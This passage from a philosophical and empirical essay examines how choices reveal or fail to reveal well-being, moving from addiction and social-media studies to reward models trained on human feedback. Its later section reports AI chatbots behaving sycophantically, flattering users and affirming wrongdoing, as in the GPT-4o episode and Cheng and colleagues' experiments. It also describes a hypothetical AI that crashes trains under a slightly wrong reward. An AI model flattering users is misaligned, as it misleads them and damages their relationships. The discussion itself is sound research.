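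None of these experimenters gave anyone a new basic desire of the kind people build their lives around, and nobody has shown that such tricks could. In the Swedish study, people were most likely to correct the false answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confident. But the results do undermine the common view that people have settled preferences and simply report them. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people partly work out what they like from what they believe they have chosen, much as an observer would. If so, a person's past choices partly shape what she wants now, and they can mislead her even when nobody is tricking her. She might pick one of two faces almost at random and come to prefer it because she picked it.

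### When a bad source leads to something good

Even if we could identify bad sources reliably, we might not want to discount the desires that come from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up new careers for her and makes her better at thinking critically about her own life. The teacher may have wronged her, but if she comes to love the subject and does well at it, that seems good for her. Likewise, when Clare finishes her first marathon in tears of joy, it is hard to say that what was once in her water bottle means she has gained nothing.

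A good source can also lead to a worthless desire. Rawls's mathematician might come to want to count blades of grass after years of thought, and be glad of both the desire and how he formed it. His desire would pass the tests of Frankfurt, Christman and Rosati. But someone who already objected to the grass counting would object just as much after learning how carefully he chose it.

Heathwood thinks the source of a desire makes no difference in itself, so an objectionable process can produce a perfectly good desire. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, he imagines that he has watched too many infomercials late at night and now wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. He expects that such desires usually vanish when the product arrives, in which case the purchase satisfies no desire. He may also have spent money he needed for other things, making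 the purchase bad for him overall. But if he is pleased when the Flowbee arrives, stays pleased with it, and could afford it, Heathwood says he is better off and that it would be paternalistic to deny this.

He also considers the complaint that an implanted desire is inauthentic, or at odds with a person's true self. He can make sense of this only as a conflict between that desire and many of her others. Under the simple theory, satisfying the implanted desire can already count as bad for her overall if it would frustrate many of those others.

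Heathwood's account of inauthenticity doesn't seem to capture what people mean by an inauthentic desire. A young woman's parents and preachers might train her from birth to want to obey, to marry early and never to leave her village. She has one wish of her own, to study medicine, and it conflicts with all the rest. On Heathwood's account, the wish to study would be the inauthentic one because it is outnumbered. Most people who talk about a true self would say the opposite, because of where the desires came from. Heathwood could reply that they are thinking about how much better her life as a doctor would be, counting the desires she would acquire and satisfy in that life. That may well be right in her case, but then the wish to study is supported by the future it would bring, and calling it authentic adds nothing.

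His position leaves more room to criticize manipulators than it first appears to. Suppose that before the coach began drugging her, Clare spent her weekends playing in a string quartet, which satisfied a desire of strength 8. Now she has lost interest in the quartet and instead satisfies a desire to run of strength 6. On the simple theory, every race adds to her well-being, but the coach has still left her worse off than she would have been without the drug. She may also have wanted, for its own sake, that nobody secretly interfere with her mind. That desire was frustrated from the first drugged bottle, whether or not she knew it.

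Neither reply helps if the coach is thorough and benevolent. He could first remove Clare's objection to interference, then give her a love of running of strength 10. A desire theorist then has to say that he did her good, and can add only that he had no right to do it. This answer is tenable, because well-being and morality are different things. Parents who secretly read their daughter's diary to help her may both help her and wrong her. Philosophers who think autonomy is itself part of a good life will say that the coach also made Clare's life worse in one respect, however much she enjoys it, but they are then adding autonomy to an objective list of goods.

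On the evidential claim, the source of a desire matters more straightforwardly, because a sign is only as good as the process that produces it. Clare's first excitement at the thought of a marathon was evidence about the drug and hardly any evidence that running would suit her. The coach's involvement also matters here, because a coach with a fee to earn picks the desires that make him money, and these will be good for his runners only by luck or where their interests coincide with his. After Clare has run for three years without the drug, her wish to go on is much better evidence that marathons are good for her.

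## Where choosing, wanting and enjoying come apart

Clare has now run for three years without the drug. An economist who never spoke to her could see that she trains in the rain and pays her own entry fees, and might conclude that running makes her life better. Such conclusions are common and often right, but this one depends on several assumptions about Clare that the economist cannot confirm by watching what she does.

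### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on what people buy, without guessing at what goes on in their heads. If a man buys curry when noodles are available at the same price, he has revealed a preference for curry. If he buys noodles the next day when curry is still available at that price, no fixed ranking of the two can explain both purchases, unless he was indifferent. An economist who observes enough consistent choices can work out a ranking of everything the man might buy. Statistical models that infer preferences from choices allow for occasional mistakes.

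Consistency of this sort says very little about how well the man is doing. A heavy drinker who picks gin over everything else, every day, passes Samuelson's test perfectly. Some economists nevertheless define being better off in terms of choice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes D. M. Winch, who wrote in a 1971 textbook that an individual counts as better off "if he is in a chosen position". For that to be more than a definition, three things have to be true of the chooser:

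- he knows what he is choosing between;
- he chooses what he most wants;
- what he most wants is good for him.

People sometimes don't know what they are choosing, as when a man buys a useless supplement for his back. Even when they do know, what they want most may not be good for them, as when a woman runs into a fire to save strangers. The assumption that people choose what they most want looks much safer, because it is hard to see why anyone would do one thing while wanting another more, unless forced.

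Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man has been working indoors all morning and longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. The man goes to visit him with a sinking heart. Afterwards he says that he wanted to go for a walk and didn't want to visit at all. A sceptical friend could answer that he was free to go for the walk, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

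Each of them seems to be saying something true, so Heathwood concludes that "want" has two meanings. In one, whatever a person freely does is what he most wanted to do. If an economist uses the word this way, the second assumption is true by definition, but the third becomes much harder to believe, because it is unclear why it should be good for a person to get whatever he is disposed to pursue.

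### "Wanting" without "liking"

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. These reactions gave the researchers a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on what the rat chose.

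*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to find the same taste disgusting, so the lip-licking was not just a leftover reflex to sugar. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but gave no sign of enjoying it more.

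Terry Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasurable reaction to a reward, from "wanting", a pull that is strongest when something reminds the animal of the reward. They put both words in quotation marks because these processes can occur without conscious feeling. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) adds that large, robust brain systems generate "wanting", while smaller, more fragile ones generate "liking".

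The most extreme demonstration involves a metal rod that gives mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid it after touching it once or twice. Experimenters used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever certain rats came near the rod. These rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. Winch's definition implies that each rat is better off every time it reaches the rod, even though, according to Robinson and Berridge, the stimulation does not make anything more pleasant and the shocks still hurt.

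Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, yet patients who have become apathetic about food still rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else does. Some Parkinson's medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Others crave far more of their dopamine medicine than their doctors prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

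In one laboratory study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users said both buttons gave a placebo, and often insisted they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices revealed a consistent preference for something they didn't know they were getting and didn't enjoy.

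Robinson and Berridge built on these findings to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated use of a drug, with breaks, makes the dopamine systems of some people overreact to anything associated with it, such as a street corner or a lighter. The overreaction can last for years after they stop taking the drug. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has passed, which is puzzling if addicts take drugs only to avoid feeling ill. The theory doesn't require that addicts stop enjoying the drug. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high.

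Other scientists put more weight on the distress of withdrawal, on habit, or on damage to self-control. Scientists also dispute whether heroin and other opioids depend on dopamine in the same way as cocaine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that their theory covers opioids but acknowledge that this is controversial. The theory also doesn't apply to everyone who uses drugs. They cite an estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

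Some critics say addiction is a choice like any other, because addicts respond to threats and payments and often decide when to take the drug. Robinson and Berridge accept these facts but think an urge can be compulsive without overpowering the will, because it "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They compare the urge to a starving person's craving when food is near, which the person might resist several times but probably not every time.

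The comparison also shows why a strong urge is, by itself, weak evidence of what is good for a person. Food is good for someone who is starving. If Robinson and Berridge are right, an addict may feel a similar pull towards a drug that gives him little pleasure and ruins him. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what food and drugs do to people, as well as how hard people try to get them.

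### Being drawn to something and merely pursuing it

A desire theorist has to decide whether satisfying an urge of this kind is good for a person. Heathwood answers by using the two meanings of "want". In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and she wants one thing more than another if she would choose it over the other. In the other sense, she wants something only if she is genuinely attracted to it. It appeals to her, she is at least a little enthusiastic about it, and she tends to think of it with pleasure. The more it appeals to her, the stronger her desire. Heathwood argues that only desires in this second sense bear on well-being.

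Heathwood imagines a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he resists every time because he knows they cause cancer. Suppose that, measured by what he chooses, his resolve has a strength of 9 and his craving a strength of 8. On the simple theory, the month comes to 9 − 8 = +1, which is slightly good, but he would say it was miserable. On Heathwood's theory, his resolve adds nothing because not smoking doesn't appeal to him, so the month comes to −8. Quitting may still be best for him overall because of the illness he avoids. But if an unrelated aneurysm killed him at the end of the month, he would have endured the cravings and gained nothing from quitting.

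The restriction also helps explain self-sacrifice. You and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full. You never regret it. As with the woman at the fire, a theory that measures desires by choices implies that giving up the slice was better for you. Heathwood can say that you gave up something you really wanted for the sake of someone you care about. But he thinks giving it away may have been better for you if you were delighted to see your friend eat it and would have felt guilty eating it yourself.

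Heathwood also borrows a case from Fred Feldman about Lois, who overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and now wants not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other she has that day. If choices determine the strength of a desire, overhearing the remark has done her an enormous amount of good. But since she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, she can't feel anything about it, and on Heathwood's theory she gains nothing.

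Parfit imagines an offer of a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug. Heathwood says that if the injections don't appeal to the woman who takes them, satisfying her craving does her no good. If they do appeal to her, and they really have no bad effects, he compares them to a new hobby that a friend has introduced her to. This comparison is easy to resist because the word "addiction" suggests illness and a ruined career, which Parfit's description excludes.

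Heathwood's two kinds of desire don't match "wanting" and "liking". Liking is a reaction to something a person already has, but she can also be attracted to things she doesn't have. A smoker's craving is a good example of "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense, yet Heathwood counts it as attraction because the smoker finds smoking so appealing.

Heathwood suggests a way to recognize attraction that might separate the cases. If a person is attracted to something and believes it is happening, she thereby takes pleasure in it. The cocaine users took no pleasure in the weak dose, so they were not attracted to it in this sense, and presumably neither were the rats to their shocks. But this brings the theory close to hedonism. If we add Heathwood's awareness condition, a person benefits only when she takes pleasure in something that has really happened. He would then disagree with hedonists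 mainly about people with false beliefs, such as the would-be novelist on Nozick's machine. He says his argument about the two senses of "desire" does not depend on this view of pleasure.

### People who feel no enthusiasm

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) objects that the restriction excludes too much. People with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest, may feel little enthusiasm for anything they are trying to do. Suppose a student with mild anhedonia finishes her degree. On Heathwood's theory, if she never felt drawn to finishing, then finishing added nothing in itself to her well-being. That seems wrong, since she had a goal and worked for years to reach it.

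Heathwood discusses a similar but more extreme case, a being that plays chess to win but has no feelings about winning. He thinks people say winning is good for it because they picture someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems detached but cares about things and even cries. A being that truly didn't mind losing would be more like a chess computer, and he finds it hard to believe that winning would be good for it.

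This is persuasive about the chess player but less so about the student. If the thought of failing upsets her, Heathwood can say that she was averse to failure and benefited by avoiding it. If she wouldn't mind failing either, it is less clear that finishing was good for her, except as a means to other things. Her case is hardest for him when she feels only a flat conviction that the degree matters. He has to treat that conviction like the smoker's resolve, though she would probably say the degree was one of the few things she still cared about.

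In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu (2025) replies to a related objection, that some severely depressed people have no desires at all and yet their lives are going badly. Yu argues that this objection is weakened because the problem arises only if these people also have no feelings. Most depressed people feel a great deal of misery, which a theory based on attraction and aversion can take into account.

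Mariqueo-Russell also points out that a desire can begin with excitement, turn into dull determination and become exciting again, all without changing its object. This suggests one state with two aspects rather than two kinds of desire. Heathwood says he could accept this. A single desire could have both a degree of influence on what a person does and a degree of felt attraction, and only the attraction would matter for well-being.

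Mariqueo-Russell instead keeps one kind of desire and denies that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Depression can leave someone's wish to see her friends as strong as ever but no longer able to get her out of bed. She is badly off because the wish goes unsatisfied. This account fits what many depressed people report better than the idea that they have stopped wanting things. But it doesn't explain how anyone could tell how strong such a desire is if neither her behavior nor her enthusiasm shows it. On either view, a person's choices are an unreliable measure of how much she wants things.

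### Leaving Facebook for a month

Social media is a useful place to look for such gaps because people spend hours a day on free services. Economists usually measure the value of a free service to its users by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. By this measure, social media is worth a lot, but the figure may be misleading if people use it out of habit or because everyone else does.

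In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) compared how much money people wanted for leaving Facebook with what happened when they left. They asked 2,743 users in the United States how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among the 61% who would do it for less than $102, the economists paid a randomly chosen group to leave and kept the rest as a comparison group.

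Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. On a combined measure of happiness, life satisfaction and similar questions, they scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. This is a small difference, enough to move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about four places. When they were free to return, they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up again.

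Economists ran a much larger test before the 2020 election and found even smaller benefits. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by about 0.04.

People in the 2018 study may have learned from a month away that they had overestimated what Facebook did for them, or the month may have changed what they wanted. They had now tried both ways of living, as Mill asked of a competent judge, which supports the first explanation. But someone who gets out of the habit of checking Facebook may come to care less about it without having been wrong before, just as Paul cares less about art after business school. People can also reasonably accept a slightly lower mood in return for knowing what is going on, and a desire theorist has no reason to assume that happiness was all they wanted.

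### Staying because everyone else stays

A student may also know exactly what Instagram does for her, use it every day and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, think that many students are in this position. Their reasoning depends on what we compare using the platform with. Write u(1, X) for how well off someone is if she uses it while a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) for how well off she is if she stays away while they use it. Then:

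value of using the platform = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The usual measure of a product's value to someone is how much better off she is using it than not using it. This equals the value to her of the product existing if people who don't use it don't mind how many others do. Suppose a student's welfare would be 0 if nobody used Instagram, −6 if everyone did, and −53 if everyone except her did. When everyone else uses it, using it is worth −6 − (−53) = 47 to her, so she uses it, even though she would be better off by 6 if it had never existed.

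In 2023 the economists tested this on more than 1,000 American college students, who had real money at stake. They asked each student how much she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They then asked how much she would need if they had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked about deactivating everyone's account, including her own, and let her either ask for money or offer to give some up to make it happen. These were the average results for active users:

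| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if they have asked the others to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

When the economists asked students why they still used the platform, the most common reason was fear of missing out. In a similar experiment with map and navigation apps, which nobody feels left out for lacking, students put a large positive value on the apps' existence, so they did not simply dislike technology companies or people staring at their phones.

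Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025 with the same conclusion. The study has some limits. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have been more willing than most to leave. The economists said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so doubts that the deactivation would happen probably made the estimates too low. In a summary for policymakers, Brookings (2026) says the finding holds at least for the students in this experiment.

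The students may also have been paying partly for other people's benefit. One might give up $20 so that her roommate would sleep better, which would show that she wanted the platform gone, but not that it made her own life worse. The comparison with maps doesn't rule this out, because few people worry that maps harm their friends.

A student can consistently rank everyone being off Instagram as the best situation and being the only one off it as the worst. The students' choices therefore don't show a failure of self-control or confusion about what they wanted. A student's daily use reveals only part of her ranking, because she can't make everyone else leave. This is a problem for economists who infer that a product benefits its users because they use it. A desire theorist can still say that the students are worse off because they aren't getting what they want.

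### What people click on and what they say they want to see

Social media companies also use choices as evidence when they rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked how well this ranking serves users of Twitter, now X. In early 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for 806 users and the newest posts from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both.

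Of the political posts that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones. So clicks were a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted on most subjects, but a poor one on politics, where people may reply to a post because it annoys them.

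The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry but had fewer posts from the other side, apparently because users preferred not to hear from their opponents. Someone who thinks citizens ought to encounter opposing views has reason to object to this feed too.

### Why choices still deserve weight

Defenders of choice can point out that surveys are no more reliable than choices. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for opinions they had never held. In a deactivation study, people know whether they have left Facebook and may guess what the researchers expect to find. Saying that you want to read more long articles about climate policy also requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up $24.

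Heathwood's distinction can also count against people's stated preferences. Suppose a woman says in a survey that she would like to see less celebrity gossip, but she opens it every evening with delight and finds the articles she asked for a chore. On his theory, her stated wish may resemble the smoker's resolve, because she may feel no attraction to what she says she wants, and the gossip may be what she wants in the sense that matters. Her clicks often don't show whether she is enjoying herself or checking compulsively, and asking her which feed she approves of doesn't settle that either.

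John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. A researcher who sees that a nurse spends an hour on Facebook after each night shift may not know that this is when her sister abroad is awake. The average gain of 0.09 standard deviations doesn't mean every participant gained. Some probably missed Facebook a great deal, and they would have been the best people to predict it.

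Someone who overrides a person's choices for her own good can also make mistakes, and may have interests of their own. Many behavioral economists answer that they only want to help people get what they would have chosen without errors of reasoning or self-control. The economist Robert Sugden thinks this assumes a perfectly rational self inside each person, with settled preferences that her psychology prevents her from acting on. He sees no reason to believe in such a self. Full-information theories had the same difficulty in defining what an ideal advisor would want. If there is no fact about what the error-free person would choose, an official who claims to act on her behalf may only be replacing her preferences with his own.

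That is a good reason not to assume that experts know better, but it doesn't show that every choice should be treated as final. People often make choices about their other choices. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let participants limit their own future screen time, and the participants used their phones substantially less. They decided in advance how much they wanted to use their phones, knowing that they would probably want more later. A later self may still object, as Paul's does, but the person who sets a limit has at least experienced both moods.

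This remedy works less well for the students on TikTok, because a limit on one student's phone leaves her just as cut off from everyone else. They would need to act together, perhaps through a university-wide rule. Such a rule would give 60% of active users in the study something they were willing to pay for, but the rest would lose an app they might value highly. Adding up the dollars does not settle whether that would be a good trade, since $24 may matter far more to one student than to another.

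## What AI systems learn from human choices and ratings

Companies that train chatbots are in much the same position as the economist who watches Clare run. They can observe which replies people pick, but they would like to know which replies are good for people. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, and good prediction does not by itself make its replies useful or safe. To improve them, most companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they think is better. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these picks by scoring each reply, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

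### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. AI researchers often call it the Boltzmann model, after a similar formula in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as a model of noisily rational choice. People usually pick what they prefer but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when the difference between the options is large. If U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that someone picks A is

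P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If β is 0, she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option.

Suppose Ines often asks a chatbot about ice sheets, and each time it offers her a short answer and a long one. She picks the short one 73% of the time. If β is 1, short answers must be worth 1 point more to her, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73. Other rates imply other gaps:

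| How often she picks the short answer | Gap in utility if β = 1 | Gap in utility if β = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 73% | 1 | −1 |
| 88% | 2 | −2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −4.6 |

To train a reward model, a company searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. These scores can also predict choices that nobody has made yet. If short answers score 1 point higher than long ones, and long ones score 1 point higher than rambling ones, the predicted chance that a rater picks a short answer over a rambling one is 88%.

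The formula estimates how strongly a person prefers one option to another from how consistently she chooses it. This works well if her choices vary only because the difference in value to her is small. But a patient might pick each of two pieces of medical advice half the time because she can't tell which is right, even though following one of them would lead to the loss of a leg. The formula would estimate the difference as zero. If she always picks correctly spelled text over misspelled text, it would estimate a very large difference, though she may hardly care about spelling.

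Companies also pool the picks of many people. If 73% of picks favor the shorter answer, it could mean that everyone prefers short answers but sometimes picks a long one by mistake, or that 73% of people always want short answers and the rest always want long ones. The scores are the same in both cases, and a chatbot trained on them will tend to give everybody short answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, add that a comparison doesn't record a person's reasons, or whether she was thinking of her own interests or the public's.

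### Values and errors in the same choices

The last column of the table describes a perverse chooser, who tends to pick whichever answer she likes less. If Ines is like this and her β is −1, picking short answers 73% of the time means they are worth 1 point less to her than long ones. Asking her to compare more answers would not show which account is right, because both predict the same picks.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. They then imagine an observer who can already predict everything she would do in every situation. Even this observer could attribute any wants at all to her by choosing a suitable planner. Applied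 to Ines, their main examples look like this:

| What Ines wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Short answers | She usually picks what she prefers |
| Long answers | She usually picks what she likes less |
| Nothing in particular | She picks short answers 73% of the time whatever she wants |
| On each occasion, exactly the answer she picks | She never makes a mistake |

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, does not help choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the perverse Ines is barely longer than the one for the sensible Ines, because it only reverses both her wants and her way of pursuing them. The last two explanations in the table may be simpler than the sensible one, since they need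 little more than a description of what she does.

A sensible explanation also has to include which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people really want would have to explain such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes a sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones, though they offer this as a conjecture.

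Knowing how someone reasons could help us infer what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on his confidence, we would know which she wanted. But we would first need to know which processes in her brain represent each of these. In practice, we would watch her on other evenings and interpret her behavior using our existing assumptions about people.

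Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

The result matters more for people whose choices fail to match what they like in one area of life than for the perverse Ines, since nobody believes that people generally pursue what they dislike. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel were not perverse about everything, and neither are people who reply to political posts because the posts annoy them. But a researcher who applies the formula with a positive β to all their choices will conclude that they like the dose and the posts. She can correct this only with other evidence. Berridge, for example, used the faces of rats,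 but he had to assume that licking their lips was a sign of pleasure.

Since 2017, researchers have tried richer assumptions about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, which psychologists call resource rationality. For example, a man who drives towards his old office on a Sunday may be saving himself the effort of planning each trip, even if he doesn't want to be at the office. On this approach, a choice is also better evidence of what someone wants if she thought about it for longer.

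Armstrong and Mindermann thought an earlier version of this idea would be extremely hard to apply, and that it wrongly treated human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection does not apply if the idea assumes only that people budget their attention in pursuit of their own goals. But long thought is not always better evidence, since giving reasons for a planted political opinion made people in the Swedish experiment hold it more firmly.

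### When the flattering answer wins

Suppose a chatbot's users pick replies that flatter or agree with them over candid ones 60% of the time, and those replies therefore score 0.4 points higher. Other things being equal, a company that trains its chatbot for the highest score will get one that flatters people whenever it can, rather than 60% of the time. AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

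On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation. OpenAI said it had been using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

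The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

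They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, followed by an AI reply that either took the writer's side or did not. They imagined themselves as the writer and gave ratings from 1 to 7. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average ratings:

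| | Reading about someone else's quarrel | Discussing their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| How good they thought the replies were | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Differences in personality and attitudes to AI explained little of the effect. One possible cause is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

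These experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chats. Some people are also better off not apologizing, and the Reddit voters may have misjudged some of the quarrels. But many people who ask for advice want to know whether they were right, or want their friend back. Someone who leaves the chat feeling vindicated when she was wrong is a little like the would-be novelist on Nozick's machine. Her rating at the end shows how she feels about the reply, but it comes too early to show whether she got what she wanted.

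A reward model with only small errors can still do significant harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the example of an AI that controls two railway switches.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value on the AI's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
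| Both turn, and they crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's values are right in three cases out of four, but it will crash the trains if it picks whatever it values most. Cross and colleagues prove that if a finite world has no state that people consider perfect, any test that allows an AI to misjudge even one state could pass an AI that would bring about the worst outcome.

The theorem shows what could pass such a test, but not how likely training is to produce it. It also concerns an AI powerful enough to bring about whichever state it values most, and a chatbot choosing between replies has much less power. For the same reason, Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard a system optimizes. For example, the system might choose at random among the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

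### Aiming at good conduct instead

Some researchers conclude that AI systems should not aim at satisfying preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a list of preferences leaves out much of the information a system needs. For example, a man's choice of the train over the plane doesn't show whether he is afraid of flying and might be happy to go by ship, or wants to reduce pollution and might object to the ship as well.

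People do not always have a preference between two options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where he is likely to be very poor, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If he did find them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, but it may not. A reward model that gives each option a single number cannot represent this lack of preference.

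Despite these criticisms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They add that people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge how well the replies follow instructions, or whether they are harmful. A rater can call a reply helpful without wanting it for herself. So companies already train chatbots to meet standards of conduct, even when they describe this as matching human preferences.

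Confusing preferences with values seems to be common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a substitute. They searched for papers that cited four well-known publications on training AI systems with human feedback, so their sample probably overstates the field's reliance on preferences.

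Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant would admit when it wasn't sure what someone wanted, and would not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It would respect a person's values even when they conflicted with her latest request, and it would refuse to help her harm others. Everyone affected by a system would help negotiate its standards. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, but the agreed rules could let copyright holders veto this.

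On this proposal, the people affected decide when a standard overrides a preference. If they don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow the rules people would hypothetically agree on. This would give a great deal of influence to whoever works out what those rules are. The standards also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because an assistant that should put Ines's values above her latest request still has to work out what her values are.

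### Richer values and better selves

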